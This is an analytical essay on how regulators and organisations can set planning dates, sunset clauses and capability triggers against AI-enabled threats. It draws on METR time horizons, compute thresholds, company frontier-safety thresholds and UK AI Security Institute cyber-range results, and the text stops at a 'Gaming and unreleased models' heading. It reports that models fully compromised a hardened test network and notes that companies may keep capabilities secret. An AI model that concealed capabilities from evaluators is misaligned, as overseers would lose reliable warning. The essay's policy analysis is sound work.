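Operations researchers use the same formula to work out how many newspapers a seller should stock. If a year of exposure costs the bank $9 million and a year of being early costs $1 million, F should be 10 percent, which puts the planning date two years away on this forecast. If exposure costs only three times as much as being early, F should be 25 percent, and the date is about three years and four months away. The median is correct only when the two costs are equal, and a committee that plans for it is assuming they are, usually without noticing.

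A bank whose migration takes three years can't meet a planning date two years away. It should start at once, accept that its chance of exposure is 21 percent, and reduce the potential damage in the meantime, for example by lowering transfer limits.

The formula is only a guide. It assumes that harm accumulates by the year, which is roughly true of fraud but not of a leaked medical record, which cannot be made private again. A planner who cannot put a yearly price on the harm should choose an earlier percentile than the formula suggests. The formula also does not account for who bears the costs. The bank bears most of C, but its customers may bear much of L, so a bank left to itself will tend to choose too late a date. This is a good reason for a regulator or standards body to set the percentile.

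A round percentile such as the 5th, 10th or 25th is precise enough for setting a planning date, as long as the reason for choosing it is written down. In the example, the 5th percentile falls at about eighteen months and the 10th at two years, but the difference depends mostly on the shape of the curve that somebody chose to draw. Events that forecasters give a 10 percent chance also may not actually happen 10 percent of the time. In 2022, superforecasters gave four AI results an average probability of just under 10 percent, and all four happened. This one bad run justifies giving more weight to people who expect a break soon, but not shifting every forecast earlier by a fixed amount, especially as forecasters have been learning from it.

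### When forecasters disagree

Averaging specialists' median dates can hide most of the risk of an early break. Suppose one specialist's median for the break is three years and another's is fifteen, each with the same relative spread as before. The first specialist thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a break within three years and the second thinks there is a 3 percent chance, which average to about 27 percent. Under a forecast centred on nine years, the average of the two medians, that chance is only 10 percent.

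The planner should average probabilities across forecasts, weighting them only if there is a reason to. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines its three forecasting methods in this way. Choosing weights is hard because a good recent record isn't enough to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds no empirical basis for ranking AI researchers, who know the subject, above or below superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

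Often the exact weights don't matter. If the bank will accept a 10 percent chance of exposure and needs three years to migrate, it should start now as long as it gives the first, more worried specialist a weight of about 15 percent or more. The committee only has to decide whether that specialist is at least that likely to be right.

An early-tail plan depends on the minority of forecasters who expect a break soon, and a panel's median discards their views. For most purposes, though, the median is the best single number, and taking it improved accuracy considerably in the 2022 tournament. Even the minority can underestimate the pace of progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030.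 Todd puts the score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that public institutions should not rely on any single forecast, and that their rules should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. This is a useful test of a finished plan, but it can't replace probabilities. Planners have to choose a single date for a budget, and almost any date looks reasonable in one of those three scenarios.

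### Does early-tail planning waste money?

A bank that finishes replacing a system at the two-year mark has a 90% chance of being early and a 50% chance of being early by at least four years. A few of the threats will never arrive. The bank's auditors will see that management scrapped a system that still worked.

The reason to accept this is that preparing too late is usually worse than preparing too early, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. It also presents serious objections. Money spent on a speculative threat is not available for present ones. Compliance costs favour large firms over small ones, and nobody can count the useful things a premature rule prevented. Taken to extremes, an appeal to catastrophic but unlikely outcomes can justify almost any expense.

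Acting early can also lead to a poor choice of safeguard. Xavier borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report 2026 to describe how a government may entrench a weak measure if it acts too soon, or leave people exposed if it waits for better evidence. For example, a bank that replaced voice checks with face checks in 2023 would have paid for one migration and might now need another.

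These costs are real, and they should be included in C. If an early replacement is expensive or likely to be the wrong one, C is large, and the formula gives a later date. The chance that the threat never comes belongs in the forecast. If the bank's specialists think there is a 30 percent chance that nobody will ever be able to forge an approval, F levels off at 70 percent, and the 21 percent in the table falls to about 15. The objection doesn't support the common habit of planning for the median, which leaves out both costs.

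Shortening the migration is often cheaper than replacing early. In the table, a bank with a one-year migration can wait two years and run the same 21 percent risk as a bank with a three-year migration that starts today. During those two years, it can learn whether the threat is real and which replacement is best. Much of the work that shortens a migration, such as listing every system that uses the old method, is still useful if the forecast turns out wrong.

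Shortening the migration helps much less with long-lived secrets. On the same forecast, an organisation that starts today and must protect its data for ten years has an 82 percent chance of exposure with a three-year migration and a 76 percent chance with a one-year migration.

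## Choosing between an expiry date, a trigger and a review

A planning date has no effect unless the standard requires someone to act on it. A sunset clause, a capability trigger or a scheduled review can create that requirement. The choice among them depends first on what would lapse if everyone forgot to act.

Suppose the bank has a rule that staff must check a caller's voice before moving money, and the rule expires at the end of 2028. The rule both obliges staff to check callers and accepts a voice check as sufficient. If the committee fails to renew it, both parts lapse, and from January 2029 staff may move money for anyone who calls. The bank would do better with a permanent rule that staff must verify every caller, and a separate rule that accepts a voice check as verification until the end of 2028. If the committee then forgot to renew the second rule, staff would have to ask for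 a PIN or an approval in the app, which would annoy some customers but keep their accounts protected.

A sunset clause is cautious when it ends an approval or credential, because people stop relying on a protection that may have become weak, but dangerous when it ends a legal duty, because the protection itself stops. US legislators have often attached sunset clauses to duties and other legal protections, and since 2023 two security laws have lapsed because Congress did not renew them in time.

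### Chemical plants after July 2023

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security began regulating security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. By 2023 its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Each had to follow a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security.

The programme's legal authority had an end date, and the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. On 26 July 2023, shortly before a recess, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The authority expired two days later, and Congress has not restored it.

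Inspections stopped, and sites no longer had to report dangerous chemicals or follow their security plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, had been making 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them. It had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. Plants could not run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. Guards could still inspect credentials that vetted workers already held, but CISA could no longer validate them. The credentials therefore remained in use after the duty to vet workers had lapsed, which is the opposite of what a careful drafter would want.

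The inspection and vetting figures come from *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), which the CISA official in charge of chemical security wrote four months after the lapse. Murray estimated that plants had by then made access decisions about 36,000 people without vetting, and that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals. Murray also thought that CISA would probably have found somebody with terrorist ties in those four months, but the programme's record doesn't quite support this. Vetting had identified "more than 10" such people in about eight years, or a little over one a year, so it would more likely than not have found none in four months. The gap has now lasted more than three years, and at that rate vetting would have found about four people in that time.

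Nobody knows how much less safe the plants are. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse and no longer kept the old inspection data in a form the auditors could readily review. When a duty to report lapses, much of the evidence about the effects of losing it disappears too. Staff cuts make the effect even harder to isolate, since the number of CISA staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

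Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work, and an earlier GAO review had found some overlap with six other federal programmes. That is a good reason to trim the programme, but with two days left the practical choice was to renew it or lose it.

### A cyber law on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims, other lawsuits and disclosure requests when they warn each other or the government about attacks. Sharing is voluntary, but defenders lose these protections when the Act lapses, so a drafter can group it with laws that impose duties.

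Congress wrote the cyber information-sharing act to last ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Later extensions moved its expiry to 30 September and then to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

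These lapses did less damage than the chemical one. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of a health-sector sharing group saw less willingness to tell the government about threats, and a software trade group's senior director said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, saw little change but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. These are impressions from people who want the law renewed, not counts of warnings sent.

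One reason for the mild effect is that companies expected Congress to renew the law. MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn* reports that the security firm Halcyon said it would keep sharing information as though the protections still applied. The companies were right. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A chemical company that expected a similar renewal in 2023 would still be waiting for it. If everybody expects a quick renewal, the deadline puts little pressure on lawmakers to reconsider the law.

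Lawmakers included the sunset clause partly to create that pressure, so that the act would keep up with changing technology, as CNAS explains. Yet the act still does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), and Congress has spent the past year on stopgaps. Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with threat warnings. An expiry date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal, and they can use it for unrelated goals. A study for the Mercatus Center similarly describes sunset reviews in US states as a tool legislatures use to bargain with the executive.

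The Trump administration has nevertheless extended the practice to existing energy rules. Under a 2025 executive order, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave various regulations a conditional expiry date of 5 December 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It later withdrew part of the plan and in November sent another rule to the White House for review. The order allows extensions of up to five years at a time. Letting a rule lapse could be harmless if it only sets the format of a filing, but not if it keeps a dam safe.

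### Fifty years of sunset laws

In 1976, Colorado passed the first state sunset law, which scheduled public agencies for termination unless legislators renewed them after a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* reports that by 1982, 36 states had some version of the law and states had ended 271 boards and agencies. Some states later repealed their laws, and others rewrote them heavily. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* says that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and that research on the laws' effectiveness has been mixed.

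Colorado's own early experience was better than that suggests. *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (March, 1982) describes a process of trial and error, with some mistakes, that eventually became cost-effective as reviewers developed their methods. Colorado still uses the system, and a state office evaluates agencies' performance. The legislature can renew an agency for up to 15 years or create one for up to ten, according to *The Sunset Process* by the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services.

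The results may be mixed partly because earlier studies combined sunsets on agencies, sunsets on rules and reviews led by the executive. Ryan Quandt's work, described in Cicero Institute's *New Research*, separates them. But most of this research concerns whether sunset laws make government leaner, and a law could do that while letting a necessary safety duty disappear. When Florida's trucking regulation expired in 1980, the state avoided this problem by dealing with truck safety in separate bills.

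Legal scholars have made a more general case for temporary laws. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because a legislature can act on poor information and decide again when it knows more. The common objection is that nobody can plan around a law that may lapse. Sofia Ranchordás replied in *Sunset Clauses and Experimental Regulations* (2015) that temporary laws can support legal certainty where circumstances are changing, because a permanent rule that no longer fits them is hard to rely on.

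Both arguments depend on the legislature making the later decision. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends sunset clauses for AI laws but admits that they often disappoint. Sponsors may win over opponents by promising a review, but the review may then omit critical information and the temporary law may become permanent. Frazier proposes setting the criteria in advance and having university researchers judge the law against them.

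Scheduled reviews have a similarly uneven record. Between 2001 and 2006, nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few, Frazier reports. A 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. That figure may overstate what reviews achieve, because a clarification can be trivial and an agency may choose to review the rules it already wants to change. Whether a review changes a rule seems to depend heavily on who is in charge, which is a weakness in a standard meant to outlast several administrations.

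### Rules that wait to begin

A sunrise clause delays a rule until some condition holds. Frazier suggests making a regulator show that it has the staff to enforce an AI law before the law takes effect. California's privacy agency, for instance, fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed the rules.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes an AI-specific condition called an automatability trigger, under which a law takes effect only when AI can cheaply do much of the work of complying with it. AI systems should become able to do much of this work, such as testing models, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. A legislature worried about regulating too early could pass a law now with such a trigger.

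Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any AI that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this now takes expensive human experts. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that

- could tell whether the law covered a model, with no more than 1 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives
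- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model
- produced a summary that a person could easily review.

The figures are placeholders, but the error rates show how hard such a trigger can be to satisfy. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 independent examples of dangerous models without a miss, and that many examples may never exist. Depending on how cautious the Secretary is, he or she could wait indefinitely or approve the test on little evidence.

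A larger problem is that the trigger delays the law until compliance costs fall, regardless of the danger in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a rule could start too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that automate compliance. The law would be safer if it started when the test existed, when evaluators found a dangerous model, or on a fixed date, whichever came first. This would give up some of the promised saving, but only where waiting had become risky or had gone on too long.

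Automation also can't reduce every compliance burden. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month wait before a company may release a model's weights, which lasts six months however good the software is. Their trigger therefore suits duties that consist mainly of testing and paperwork.

GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and extended the 2015 information-sharing act through fiscal 2035. Putting the shorter limit on the restriction of state safety laws and the longer one on a protection is sensible, because states could regulate again after three years if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time without a way to end the restriction early, given Lifland and colleagues' forecast of AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers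 in 2027.

### Reviews that nobody has to start

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues that the EU's many provisions for updating its digital laws rarely oblige anyone to act. Schrepel scored eight EU acts adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptability. About three-quarters of the acts require that some data be collected about their effects. But six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make supposedly mandatory reviews optional, and in all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission propose changes on grounds that include technological breakthroughs, but does not require it to propose any.

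Schrepel would keep basic principles stable, put technical details in rules that officials can change quickly, and let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review when a measure crosses a set level. (One of the criticisms is mistaken. Article 7 of the AI Act allows the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list as well as add them.)

The main argument against changing rules often is that predictable rules help firms plan. Murray points out that chemical companies could plan their security budgets years ahead because the programme was steady. A firm that expects next year's requirements to differ may postpone an expensive safeguard. Groups that can start reviews may also use them to reopen arguments they have lost.

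This is a good reason to limit how often requirements change, but it doesn't favour leaving the decision to the Commission's discretion. Companies can read a published trigger and estimate when it will fire, which is harder with a phrase like "where appropriate". A trigger can also require officials to hold a review and publish reasons by a deadline, without fixing the result in advance. A review takes time, so this approach suits a broad law better than the approval of a security check that is failing.

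### A decision table

Three facts narrow the choice for an approval or credential: whether testers can measure the capability that would break the protection, how long migration takes, and whether it would be worse to keep a weak protection too long or to withdraw a sound one too soon. In the table, a "short" migration time means that the owner can replace the protection within the warning a test would give or, if no test exists, within weeks.

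| Can testers measure the capability? | Migration | Keeping a weak protection is worse | Withdrawing a sound one is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short | A trigger ends the approval automatically, with a latest date behind it | A trigger starts a review with a deadline, and the approval continues meanwhile |
| Yes | Long | Migration starts now, the approval ends on the planning date, and a trigger can end it sooner | Migration starts now, a trigger stops new uses, and old uses end when the replacement is ready |
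| No | Short | Brief approvals lapse unless the owner produces fresh evidence | A scheduled review decides, with a fallback already tested |
| No | Long | Migration starts now, and the approval ends on the planning date | Migration starts now, and scheduled reviews set the end date |

The bank's voice check, which testers can measure but which takes eighteen months to replace, belongs in the second row. The bank would rather inconvenience customers than let thieves in. A public service that sends login codes by text message may have the opposite preference, because some people have no other way to reach their benefits.

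In every case in the table, long migrations start now, even if the owner would rather wait for certainty. The table also depends on somebody running the tests, so a capability that testers could measure but don't belongs in the "No" rows.

### Putting a latest date behind a trigger

A trigger can miss a break, and an end date can come too late. Using both reduces the damage considerably. In the earlier example of the bank's app, the invented forecast gave a 50 percent chance that attackers could forge approvals within six years. Suppose the bank can switch to a fallback at once, and its tests have an 80 percent chance of detecting a break promptly, whenever it happens.

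| When the bank stops relying on the app | Average time in use after a break |
|---|---|
| After four years, with no testing | 6 months |
| When a test detects a break, or otherwise after ten years | 9 months |
| When a test detects a break, or otherwise after four years | 1 month |

The averages count a future without a break as zero. A fairly good test with a distant end date does worse here than an earlier date with no test. However, the four-year date retires a working app about two times in three, so most committees would want to be able to renew the approval. The evidence for renewal should come from a different source than the trigger's test, such as fraud investigations or a second team of testers. Otherwise a break that the test misses will also go undetected at renewal.

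The bank could accept a voice check alone for transfers until the earliest of three dates: the end of 2028, thirty days after the check fails its quarterly test, or the end of any quarter in which nobody ran the test. The last condition prevents the bank from keeping the approval by cancelling the test.

The drafter should write a duty so that it continues until a replacement is in force or the legislature repeals it. A review can still force a debate, and a trigger can tighten the requirement. If legislators also want an expiry date, they can put it on the exemptions. GAO's earlier review of the chemical programme found that excluding certain facilities left possible gaps. If Congress had put the sunset clause on those exclusions, its failure to act in July 2023 would have brought more sites under the rules instead of releasing all 3,200 that were already covered.

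## Writing capability triggers that fire in time

The bank's rule ends voice-only transfers thirty days after the voice check fails a quarterly test. That leaves enough time to move callers to PINs, but enrolling them all in the app takes eighteen months. To finish enrolment before the voice check fails, the bank needs a second trigger that fires while the check still works.

A working trigger has seven parts. If the bank had written both triggers in 2020, when convincing synthetic voices were harder to make, it might have filled in the parts like this.

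| Part | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of attempts in which a synthetic voice passes the check |
| Level | One in 1,100 for the early trigger, one in 100 for the late one |
| Who measures | An outside firm that the bank's auditors choose, using the best software on sale |
| How often | Every quarter |
| Action | The early trigger starts enrolment in the app, and the late one ends voice-only transfers within thirty days |
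| Who may override | The chief executive, once, for up to sixty days, with written reasons to the regulator |
| If measurement fails | A quarter without a valid test counts as crossing both levels |

The bank needs an override because tests can go wrong, for example if the testers work from cleaner recordings than a criminal could get. Without the sixty-day limit, though, the chief executive could ignore the trigger indefinitely.

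### Working back from the breaking level

The early level depends on how long the bank needs to respond. Suppose the pass rate doubles every six months. Migration takes 18 months, and the quarterly test may take up to three more to detect the change. In those 21 months the rate doubles three and a half times, which multiplies it by about 11. To stay below one in 100 until everyone has moved to the app, the bank has to start when the rate is about one in 1,100.

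In general, if an indicator doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger must sit at

breaking level × 2^(−L/d).

L starts when the indicator crosses the level, even if nobody notices until later, so it includes the wait for the next test, the time to run it and report the result, and the time to decide and migrate.

If the response takes a long time, the trigger may have to be set too low to measure. To be 95 percent confident that the pass rate is below one in 1,100, testers need about 3,400 attempts with no passes. If the bank can pay for only 1,000 attempts, they cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.3 percent, and a trigger at that level gives about ten months' warning instead of 21. The bank would then have to shorten the migration or find an indicator that changes earlier. One candidate is the average similarity score its software gives to the synthetic voices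 it rejects.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Some protections have no test of their own, so their owners may look for a general measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

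A two-hour horizon therefore describes a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it, which is usually much less. The AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. An agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

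Suppose a protection would fail once AI could carry out attacks that take a human expert 100 hours, and that this time horizon doubles every four months. An owner who needs 24 months to respond must set the trigger at 1.6 hours, while one who needs eight months can set it at 25 hours.

A four-month doubling time is already slightly out of date. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and shows recent models completing tasks that take a person about a working week. The table shows where the trigger belongs for the same 100-hour breaking level. The last column is a guess at what would happen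 if progress sped up much more.

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 minutes |
| 8 months | 45 hours | 25 hours | 21 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 months | 74 hours | 59 hours | 56 hours | 35 hours |

With the horizon at about 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 100 hours in less than five months. The owner who needs three months still has time, but the other two should have started already.

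A trigger based on an outdated doubling time can fire too late. An owner who assumed a doubling time of seven months and wanted 24 months' warning would have set the trigger at 9.3 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, the owner would have got about 12 months' warning.

### How far to trust the reading

The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would change the warning time by more than four months. It would cancel out if the same error affected the breaking level, but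 an owner will usually estimate that level from real attacks rather than METR's tasks.

The estimates were least reliable just as AI approached levels that might matter. In METR's January 2026 task set, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the latest trend, the lower bound is about fifteen months short of the 100-hour level and the upper bound about two months short, so a committee reading that result couldn't tell whether it had a year to spare or little time left. METR has since added longer tasks.

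Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from two minutes to 30. A horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. An owner who needs three years to respond, with a four-month doubling time, would set the trigger at 12 minutes. That is within the range where difficulty barely rises, so the owner would probably get less warning than the formula implies.

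METR also expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so an owner who can test the protection directly should do that and use the time horizon mainly to decide how often to test.

### London's flood plan

London has long planned its flood defences by lead time. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, protects the areas upstream from storm tides. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency and its partners must strengthen the defences before water levels reach stated thresholds. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) gives two of these thresholds. The first is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The second is reached when the water level that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at the barrier in any year rises above 6.5 metres. The first is a particularly good indicator because anyone can count closures, and too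 many of them leave engineers too little time to maintain the gates.

Planners estimate when the water will reach each threshold and count back from that date. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that an upgraded or new barrier must be working by 2070. Design and construction take many years, so the agency has to choose an option by 2040. Until then it needs rights to the land for every option, because securing land only after the choice could make the project late. If sea-level projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required heights of the defences stay the same.

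The deadlines have already moved. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reviewed ten indicators, including sea level, and the first full update of the plan followed in 2023. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier option moved from 2050 to 2040. The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream upgrades, instead of five.

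The last two changes were about how long people take to plan and approve things. An owner who watches only the threat will miss errors in estimating that time. If the bank's eighteen-month migration really takes 27 months, its early trigger should be about one in 3,200 instead of one in 1,100, even though voice cloning hasn't improved any faster.

The comparison has limits, because the sea rises slowly and nobody gains from hiding its level. AI companies can release a much better model overnight, and they may have reasons to keep its abilities secret.

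### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on capability tests. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's law both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and Illinois also has a compute threshold.

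Compute is attractive as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a capability test needs a model to test. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms and designs. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After about 27 months, a model trained with 10^25 operations can do what once took 10^26, but it falls below California's threshold.

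That drift may be speeding up. Cotra estimates that compute multipliers at Anthropic are growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. At that rate, the 27 months in the example would shrink to between nine and eleven. Cheaper chips also let more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, so a fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

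The EU's arrangement is more flexible. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong there. But the Commission decides when a change has become necessary, which is the weakness Schrepel found throughout the EU's digital laws. In California only the legislature can change the threshold, although a state department must advise it every year from 2027.

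Compute therefore works best as a first filter for identifying which developers have to run capability tests. What happens next should depend on the results.

### The companies' own thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the capability thresholds that AI companies had set themselves for cyberattacks as of January 2026. OpenAI had two levels. A model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. A model reached Google DeepMind's threshold if it gave attackers enough help to cause additional expected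 harm "at severe scale".

None of these definitions contains a number. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. The small AI company Magic came closest to this, with conditions such as a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find a new flaw. Even that condition is hard to test, because nobody knows exactly what such an attacker spends now.

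Because thresholds are vague and tests are imperfect, companies have sometimes applied safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. This approach rightly requires a company to show that stricter safeguards are unnecessary, just as aviation requires a company to show that an old qualification still holds. A standard can do the same by having the trigger fire when testers can no longer show, with a stated level of confidence, that the capability is below the threshold.

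A company can also rewrite its thresholds or what it promises to do when it reaches them. Early versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause. The February 2026 version replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for both choices is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But because a company can change such promises by itself, nobody outside it should plan around them.

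Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches it when

- it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research
- the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

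That assessment found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A threshold of two sits in the middle of that range, so whether the company has crossed it depends on the burden of proof. It has not if the policy requires proof that progress has doubled, but it has if the policy applies unless the company can show that progress has not doubled. If the policy doesn't specify which, the decision falls to whoever interprets the result, in this case the company the threshold is supposed to restrain.

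### When the hardest test is too easy

An indicator can also stop measuring progress once models reach its upper limit. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. By 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every completed run. The builders had hardened that network and left no deliberate way in. However, the test conditions favored the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

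An owner who had waited for the first success on the hardest range would have had no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded, while both newer models succeeded every time. A trigger that needs eight or 24 months' notice can't rely on a pass rate that goes from zero to 100 percent between one model and the next.

The range also can't measure how much better the next model is, because a perfect score leaves no room for improvement. Other measurements can, such as the median cost of a successful attack, which was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can also add active defenders. But a harder range takes time to build, so a standard should require testers to start work on a replacement well before models solve the current one, perhaps when a model completes half of its steps. If a model gets a perfect score before a replacement is ready, the standard should treat the level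 as crossed.

### False alarms

Triggers set this early will sometimes fire when no danger is near. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's scale greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If attacks were like that internal work, a trigger on METR's scale would fire at least eighteen months too early at the current pace.

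METR accepts part of this, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of a result than when automatic checks do. However, many attacks resemble the clean tasks more than the messy ones. An intruder usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, can try again on another target, and doesn't have to meet a manager's standard for good research. The cyber range results are consistent with this, so an owner shouldn't divide METR's numbers by 33 when planning against intruders.

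Making false alarms less disruptive is better than waiting for certainty. An early trigger can start only the easy preparation and leave the harder switch to a later trigger. The owner could also require two failed tests in a row, but with quarterly tests that shortens the warning by three months. To compensate, the trigger level for an indicator that doubles every 3.6 months would have to be divided by 1.8.

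### Gaming and unreleased models

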